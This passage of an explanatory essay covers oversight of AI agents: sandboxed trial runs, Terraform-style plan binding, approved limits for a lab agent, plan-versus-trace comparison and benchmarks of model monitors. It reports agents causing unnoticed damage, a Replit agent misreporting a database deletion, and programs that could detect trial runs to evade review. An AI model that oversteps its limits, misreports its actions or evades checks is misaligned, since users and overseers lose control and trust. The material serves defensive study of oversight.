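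YoloFS also shows the agent a summary of the changes after each command and lets it return to an earlier snapshot, so it can correct mistakes before the user sees them. Returning to a snapshot doesn't help once a program has read a secret, so YoloFS can ask the user before a program opens a sensitive file such as a private key.

The researchers tested this with Claude Code on 11 small tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user about the other one. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes but thought they were part of the task. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal for a deployment.

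In those three tasks the original files were still intact, so a user could have discarded the changes. We don't know how often a busy user would have done so, because a program played the user. The program also answered permission questions in 112 routine tasks, averaging 0.4 answers per task with YoloFS and 0.9 with Claude Code on its own. Both completed nearly all the tasks. A user who faces fewer questions may have more attention left for the final review.

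Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 102 dangerous tasks, reproducing the commands and summaries that YoloFS gives the agent. Both approaches ran inside Claude Code, with the same model acting as the agent.

| | Ended in harm | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the changes afterwards (YoloFS) | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| A separate reviewer decides first (CAPER) | 6.9% | 40.2% |

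Undoing worked well when the agent with YoloFS tried it, but the agent undid nothing in about a third of the runs. Only 3 of the 66 runs in which it undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing.

The researchers judged the files as the agent left them, before any user had reviewed them, so the 35.3% is closer to how often a YoloFS user would have damage to catch than to how often the user would suffer harm. That is still a lot to catch in a final review, which may come after dozens of commands.

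An agent that has just chosen a command probably tends to see the results as progress, as in the deployment that deleted its own source code. But the comparison doesn't prove that using a separate judge caused the gap, because CAPER's reviewer also decided before the agent had received the output and had explicit instructions to check the effects against the user's request. Giving the acting agent the same instructions might close part of the gap.

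On SABER, the harm rate with YoloFS was 21.2%, about the same as with no approval. Some of the harm in SABER consists of sending credentials over the network, which holding back file changes doesn't prevent.

### What the copy leaves out

In the disk-space case, a trial run of the deletion would still miss the effect on the invoices, because the billing job doesn't run until the end of the month. A trial run shows an effect on another program only if that program also runs in the copy.

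With try, a command can start from the uncommitted results of earlier ones, as Lamprou and colleagues explain, so the administrator could run all three steps of the plan in the same private copy, followed by the server's scheduled jobs. The billing job would then fail in the copy, and the administrator would discover the problem without having to anticipate it. This works only if the job is on the same server, and the administrator has to make sure that the trial doesn't send real invoices to customers.

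Any action that reaches outside the copy has real effects, so CAPER switches off the network and reports where a program tried to connect. But the failed connection may change what the program does next. A script that would have downloaded a list of files and deleted those files may stop with an error before deleting any.

Other designs delay the message. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds emails and requests to outside services in an "outbox" while the agent works on a private copy of the files. It checks the whole task before sending anything, because it can't recall a message afterwards. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) stops each request at a proxy, a program between the computer and the network. The proxy forwards the request only if fixed rules allow it, given what the agent's commands have done so far. If the same command does something forbidden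 after the request is forwarded, *Tether* can still discard the command's changes to files, but it can't recall the request.

An outbox suits a notification that needs no reply, but it works much less well for a request if the agent needs the reply for its next step. Sun and colleagues had already recognised that a proxy holding back a change has to respond to later queries as if the change had gone through. Doing this for the deletion at PocketOS would have required a working imitation of Railway, including the rule that deleting a volume deletes its backups. A trial run with the network off would have shown only an attempt to contact Railway.

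Some services, such as databases, make a trial run easy. A database can make changes inside a transaction and undo them until a program commits them. Zhang and colleagues hold the transaction open while their system compares the changes with the approved ones. In their invoice example, the system finds the extra notification and cancels it along with the change to the payment status. But a request to a remote payment provider can't be held open this way. If the reply gets lost, nobody knows yet whether the money has moved. The system then stops, because trying again could pay the invoice twice.

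A trial run shows only what a program does under the conditions at the time. A clean-up script that deletes files only when the disk is 99% full will delete nothing in a trial run on a half-empty disk. If the administrator then schedules it to run every night, they will have approved it without seeing what it deletes. A hostile program could also detect that it is in a trial run and behave harmlessly until the run ends. Wu and colleagues had no such program in their benchmarks, and Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against accidents, not programs written to evade it.

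A command can also set up later harm, for example by adding a scheduled job that uploads files every night. The trial run shows that the command added a job, but not what the job will do, so the reviewer again has to predict its effects from the text. CAPER's instructions tell the reviewer to look for commands like this.

SABER has a small group of such tasks, in which the harm is something left on the system. CAPER cut harm on them from 20.4% to 7.4%. When CAPER was an add-on to Claude Code, the harm rate was still 18.5%, perhaps because CAPER checked only shell commands and Claude Code can also edit files with its own tools.

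### Keeping the state that the reviewer saw

Suppose an agent tries out the log deletion at noon and the administrator approves the report at three. The agent then runs the same command on the real server. If a colleague has restored old billing logs to that folder since the trial, the command deletes them too, although they were not in the report.

Security researchers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 everyday agent tasks involving things like bank accounts, calendars and travel bookings. In 56 of them, one step relied on something an earlier step had read, which could have changed in between. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that a web page can change even in the short time between an agent picking a button and clicking it.

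CAPER closes this gap by running an approved command only once, so the command can't find different files on a second run. The trial run serves as the real run, and the reviewer decides only whether to keep its result. This also works for a script that picks files at random, because it has already picked them when the reviewer reads the report.

Keeping the tested state is simple for CAPER because only the agent uses the container. On a live server, the logging service keeps writing while the administrator reads the report. If the system replaced the real log folder with the tested copy, it would erase three hours of new entries. It should therefore apply only the changes from the trial run, which here means deleting 412 named files.

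Even then, somebody may have changed one of those files since the trial run. Sun and colleagues concluded that no system can guarantee a consistent result automatically unless it delays or blocks the other programs on the machine. After a conflict, they recommend repeating the trial run or letting the user decide how to combine the changes. Chen and colleagues' system records the intended changes before committing them, and commits only if the files still match that record.

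For the log deletion, the system can check that the 412 files haven't changed since noon. If they haven't, it removes them and leaves the colleague's restored logs in place, because those aren't on the list. If any of the files has changed, the system should run the trial again and show the administrator a new report.

The restart of the logging service can't be handled this way, because restarting it in the copy produces no changed file to transfer. The agent has to restart the real service after the approval. The trial run can still show the administrator roughly how long the restart takes, though a busy server may need longer than its copy did.

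## Holding the execution to the plan

A request to a hosting company, like the restart of the logging service, has to happen for real. For such actions, the system can refuse anything the reviewer did not approve, and somebody can afterwards compare the plan with what happened. An approved plan in Claude Code or Gemini CLI does not by itself restrict what the agent does, but plans in Terraform, the program for setting up cloud servers, are much stricter.

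### How Terraform binds a run to its plan

A Terraform user writes a configuration, which describes the servers, databases and other resources a company should have. Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of the resources that exist, and makes a plan by comparing the two. It plans to create a resource that is only in the configuration, delete one that is only in the state, and update one whose settings differ. If Terraform can't change a setting in place, it plans to delete the resource and create a new one.

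When a program works out the plan, it can reveal side effects that the user never thought about. In *Create a Terraform plan*, a tutorial from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, the user changes one secret key. The plan shows "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", because a resource that depends on the key can't be updated in place and has to be replaced. The user wanted only a new key, but Terraform worked out that the change required a deletion and included it in the plan.

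*Planning Behaviors*, a guide for Terraform's developers, states that any action with externally visible side effects should go through a plan before Terraform applies it. The guide notes some historical exceptions, including older commands that mostly offer no preview.

A user can save a plan to a file and later have Terraform carry out only the changes in that file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, passing the file to Terraform counts as approval, so Terraform doesn't prompt for confirmation. Each saved plan also carries the serial number of the state it was based on. Terraform compares this number with the latest one, according to *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum. This check protects a company that approves a plan on Monday and runs it on Friday, but only against changes that Terraform has recorded. Editing a server by hand doesn't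 change the serial number.

Saving the plan can have the side effect of writing passwords and keys to the file in plain text, even those the user has marked as sensitive. HashiCorp warns users to keep the file secure.

### Values that are "known after apply"

Terraform can't predict every result. A cloud company chooses a new server's identifier only when it creates the server, so the plan marks that value "known after apply".

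Terraform's developer documentation describes how the program treats such values. A plugin called a provider, which communicates with a particular cloud service, predicts the result of each change, and Terraform shows the prediction to the user. After the user approves, Terraform asks for a second prediction, because some of the missing values are now available. The provider then makes the change and returns the actual result. At each stage, Terraform applies the same rule:

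- If the earlier value was known, the later value must be identical.
- If the earlier value was unknown, the later value can be anything of the right type.

According to HashiCorp's *Plan Modification*, Terraform reports the error "Provider produced inconsistent result" if an update contradicts a known value. For historical reasons, plugins built with Terraform's original development kit are exempt from some errors of this kind.

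A limit of "anything of the right type" can be weak. One of the unknown values in HashiCorp's tutorial is whether the new server gets a public internet address. The value can only be yes or no, so a reviewer who approves the plan has accepted either one. A user can write "no" in the configuration, which makes the value known and lets Terraform enforce it.

The error also comes after the provider has changed the remote system, and it can be a false alarm. HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply* gives an example in which Terraform can't find a network rule that should exist. This often happens because the cloud service takes a moment to show a recent change everywhere.

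Terraform allows a planned change not to happen. HashiCorp gives an example in which the plan lists two updates and only one takes place. The other depended on data that Terraform had to reread during the run, and the data hadn't changed. Zhang and colleagues' database system would have counted this as a mismatch.

### What Terraform can't put in the plan

Terraform plans changes only to the resources it manages. Suppose a company keeps its old logs in a cloud folder that Terraform manages, and an administrator removes the folder from the configuration. The plan will list one deletion. If somebody set up a billing job by hand that uses those logs to produce invoices, the plan will not include the effect on invoices.

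Terraform's information is incomplete even for the resources it manages. Its developer documentation describes a plan as predicting the "approximate effect" of a change, and calls reading back a resource's current settings a best effort. Some settings can be written but not read, and a cloud company may have added features that the provider can't query.

Users can also attach scripts, called provisioners, that run when Terraform creates or deletes a resource. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* recommends trying every alternative first, because Terraform "cannot predictably model" what provisioners do. An older version of the documentation says this is because they "can in principle take any action".

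A newer feature, actions, lets Terraform start jobs in other systems. Schmidt (2025), who works on Terraform, recommends it to developers who want to trigger a side effect, such as running a script or sending a webhook (an automatic message from one program to another). Users can preview an action in a plan, so the feature fits the rule about externally visible side effects. But HashiCorp's *Invoke an action* notes that actions don't affect the state of Terraform's resources. If an action calls a function that emails every customer, the reviewer may see the call in the plan but not the emails, and Terraform's state won't change.

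A deletion listed in a plan may not delete anything. HashiCorp's sample code for plugin developers includes a warning that "destroying" a certain resource only removes it from Terraform's records, and that the user has to delete the real one by hand.

### Approving limits instead of a list

An agent's harness could enforce a plan in a similar way, by keeping the approved list of tool calls and blocking all others. For the disk-space plan, the list would contain 412 named deletions, one restart and one edit to a configuration file. If the deletions freed too little space, the agent couldn't then delete the database backups. But it also couldn't correct a misspelled service name. A fixed list doesn't work for jobs in which each step depends on the result of the last, so for those the reviewer can approve limits instead.

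Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describe an agent that worked this way in a chemistry laboratory. Chemists had prepared 28 small wells, 24 of them with different recipes for making an organic dye and four as controls. The agent chose the order in which an instrument measured the wells, interpreted the results and ranked the recipes. It had first drafted limits from the researcher's requirements, and the researcher had approved them. The agent could make an injection, meaning one measurement of one sample, only if

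the well is approved, and the method is approved, and the volume is approved, and injections so far < budget.

Software outside the language model checks each request, and some of the checks run on the computer that controls the instrument. The researcher can therefore leave the agent alone for long periods. In one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results without a message from the researcher.

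The software refused or deferred 12 of 465 tool calls. Once, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled it to act. Most of the others were practical conflicts, such as submitting a well that was already in the queue. Nobody used the emergency stop. No submission used an unapproved method or exceeded the budget, so the campaign is good evidence that the checks handle routine conflicts but weak evidence that they would stop an agent that tried to exceed its limits.

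During the run, about 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went into the campaign record outside the approval step. This did no harm, since the researcher wanted the change and the agent made only 20 injections that counted towards the budget. But an auditor who compared the run with the final record could easily assume that 30 had gone through approval. A system should keep the approved version unchanged and store any amendment separately, with the name of the person who made it.

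What a limit counts also matters. Twelve further injections did not count toward the budget, 11 of them because they happened before the researcher approved the campaign.

A limit can even change what the agent does within it. Liu and colleagues later ran the agent on a simulated instrument that returned the stored measurements. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. But when the budget covered all 28 wells, the agent went through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st injection. This happened in a single run, but it suggests that a generous budget can change how the agent searches.

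A call within all the limits can still have an effect that nobody listed. The researchers describe the laboratory's checks as "operational rather than chemical", meaning that they control what reaches the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. Suppose an approved well contains a residue that sticks inside the instrument and distorts the next ten measurements. Every check would still pass, because the well, method, volume and budget are all as approved.

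The same is true of the log deletion. A limit of 500 files, all older than 30 days and all in one folder, still permits the deletion that ruins the invoices. Blocking unapproved actions does not prevent the unlisted effects of approved ones.

### Comparing the plan with the trace

To find those effects, somebody has to compare the plan with evidence of what happened. The main evidence is the trace, the record that the system makes of a run. If D is the set of effects the plan declared and O is the set of consequential effects observed, the comparison produces three groups:

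declared and observed = D ∩ O

undeclared = O \ D

declared but not observed = D \ O.

For the disk-space plan, the evidence is in several places and becomes available at different times.

| Effect | Group | Where the evidence is | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs older than 30 days are gone | Declared and observed | The trace of the deletions | Immediately |
| New logs fill the disk more slowly | Declared and observed | Measurements of disk use | After several days |
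| The service records no events for two minutes | Undeclared | The times of entries in the new logs | After the restart |
| Billing can't calculate this month's invoices | Undeclared | The billing job's error messages | At the end of the month |
| The restart frees space held by deleted files | Declared but not observed | Free space just before and after the restart | After the restart |

The 412 deletions, the restart and the edit in the trace of the agent's run match the plan step for step, so the run would pass a check of plan adherence. The failed invoices appear only in another program's records.

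The measurements also have to be taken at the right moments. Deleting the logs frees space, so comparing free disk space before the first step and after the last would seem to confirm that the restart freed some too. Only measurements taken just before and just after the restart show that it freed none.

Changes that other people make during the run, such as a colleague's file uploads, can also appear in the comparison as the agent's. Terraform's developers deal with the same problem by distinguishing "drift", a real change made outside Terraform, from "normalization", where a service returns the same value in a different form. A trace helps if it records which program made each change.

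An undeclared effect may already be doing harm, so somebody should investigate it and make sure later plans include it. A declared effect that didn't occur in one run may not matter, but if the restart repeatedly frees no disk space, the agent should check whether the service is holding deleted files open before it plans another restart.

### Messages, reads and other effects that leave no difference

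The easiest comparison uses snapshots of the system from before and after the run. This works well for files and settings, but it can miss some actions. Reading a password file doesn't change it, and a message sent through an outside service may leave no trace on the server that sent it. A program can also copy customer data to a temporary file, upload it and delete the file, which leaves the two snapshots identical.

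A system call trace, such as the one behind CAPER's reports, can catch all of these. Comparing the project's files might have shown nothing in the run with the supposed dependency check.

A local trace still covers only the agent's side of an exchange. It may show that a program sent four kilobytes to an address, but encryption can hide the contents, and the trace doesn't record what the recipient did next. For an email, the mail service's log has the list of recipients. In the PocketOS case, a trace from the agent's computer would have shown one request containing a volume's identifier, and only Railway's records could have shown what happened to the backups. Comparing the execution with the plan therefore requires records from the systems that received the requests, and the user may not be able to get them.

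### How well monitors find consequential decisions

A program can compare two lists of files, but it takes judgement to recognise which of an agent's many choices the user would want to know about. Sun and colleagues tested models as monitors with AgentMonBench, a benchmark they published in October 2026. It has three subsets of 100 cases each:

- *SpecGAP* is the most similar to looking for omissions in a plan. The researchers took detailed descriptions of software and deleted 484 requirements from them, usually four or five per description. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer mentions, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
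- *SilentSwap* is the test with five changed behaviours in each software project. In one example, the code accepts an answer with a similar meaning where the description requires an exact match.
- *FeedbackTrace* is the test with real coding sessions. The monitor has to name the decision that the user later objected to and cite one or two pieces of evidence for it.

The researchers tested eight models with the original material and again with a version that a program had organised by behaviour. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

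| Subset | What the score measures | Original material | Organised material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing requirements without reporting false ones | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the changed lines of code | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

These numbers don't all mean the same thing. The SpecGAP score combines precision P, the share of reported gaps that are real, with recall R, the share of real gaps that the monitor reported:

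score = 2PR / (P + R).

A monitor that reports six gaps and finds three of the five real ones has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.6, for a score of about 0.55. Partial matches earn half credit. The SilentSwap score measures the overlap between the lines the monitor identified and the lines the researchers changed.

The FeedbackTrace score is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited correct evidence for the decision that the user later objected to. Scores ranged from 34% to 55% with the original record and from 37% to 61% with the organised one. Citing the right evidence doesn't prove that the monitor understood the decision. Two other language models judged that separately, giving 1 for a full match with the reference description and 0.5 for a partial one. The averages ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 with the original record and were only slightly higher with the organised one (0.28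 to 0.52).

All eight models ran with their reasoning switched off or set to low, so they could probably do better. But the test was easier than real monitoring in one way, because the monitor was told that every session contained a decision worth checking. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of the original records to 42% in the longest third.

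The researchers measured false alarms in a separate test of the same three models, with 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that didn't. With the original records, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its warnings carried almost no information. GLM-5.3 separated the groups best, flagging 54% and 16% with the organised records. At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 sessions contained a decision worth checking, GLM-5.3 would flag about 11 of them, along with about 157 of the other sessions. A user would have to review about 15 flagged sessions to find each such decision, and nine of the 20 would go unflagged.

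### The agent's report and the system's record

The disk-space agent reported success, and as far as it knew, this was true. If it didn't know about the billing job when it wrote the plan, it still won't know when it writes the report, so the two can agree because both contain the same mistake about the server. An agent can also be wrong about its own actions, as when Replit's agent wrongly told a user that nobody could restore the database it had deleted.

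In AgentMonBench, Sun and colleagues treat a tool call without a confirmed result as proof only that the agent attempted something. They require the matching result from the tool to support a claim that the action succeeded. Their scoring also separates checks the agent claims to have made from those it actually made.

Researchers added a review method to OpenAI's Codex and tested it on five research tasks based on documented problems, running each task once with the review on and once with it off. In one task, the checks on a connection to an outside service passed, but they had used a stored response. The record contained no live request, so the connection remained untested. Codex disclosed this only when the review was on. With one run per condition, the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how often the review would help.

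The agent's report is still useful as a list of claims to check against the record. The record has to be stored where the agent can't edit it, and ideally more than one system should contribute to it. In the chemistry laboratory, the agent's service stores the agent's tool calls, while software on the instrument's computer uploads the measurement files. Each measurement the agent reports should have a matching file from the instrument.

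A record also omits anything that happens before it starts or after it ends. Liu and colleagues counted 12 blocked requests, but that count leaves out one more refusal that came after they had exported the trace.

### When the comparison comes too late

The company can complete its comparison only when the billing job fails, weeks after the logs have gone. The administrator can add a note for future agents that billing reads this folder at the end of the month, so the next plan can include a step to copy the logs first, but this won't bring back this month's invoices. Terraform's error about inconsistent results has the same limitation, since it appears only after the provider has acted.

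Comparing after every step can at least prevent further harm. If the first deletion produces an unexpected result, the system can stop the agent before the restart, and it can roll back local changes if it has kept a copy.

Comparisons over many runs also let a company estimate how often its plans omit a consequential effect. If it compares n typical runs and finds no omissions, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

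3 / n.

After 300 clean runs, up to 1% of plans could therefore still omit something. Even that limit covers only effects that would appear in the records by the time of the comparison. A company that compares each run on the same day would count only the two-minute gap as an omission from the disk-space plan.

The company can sometimes delay the irreversible step until it has more evidence that the step is safe. The agent could move the old logs to cheaper storage for 40 days instead of deleting them, which is long enough to cover the next billing run. If billing fails, the administrator can restore the logs and run it again. If nothing fails, the agent can delete the logs with much better evidence that they aren't needed than it had when it wrote the plan, though a program that needs them only once a year could still lose them.
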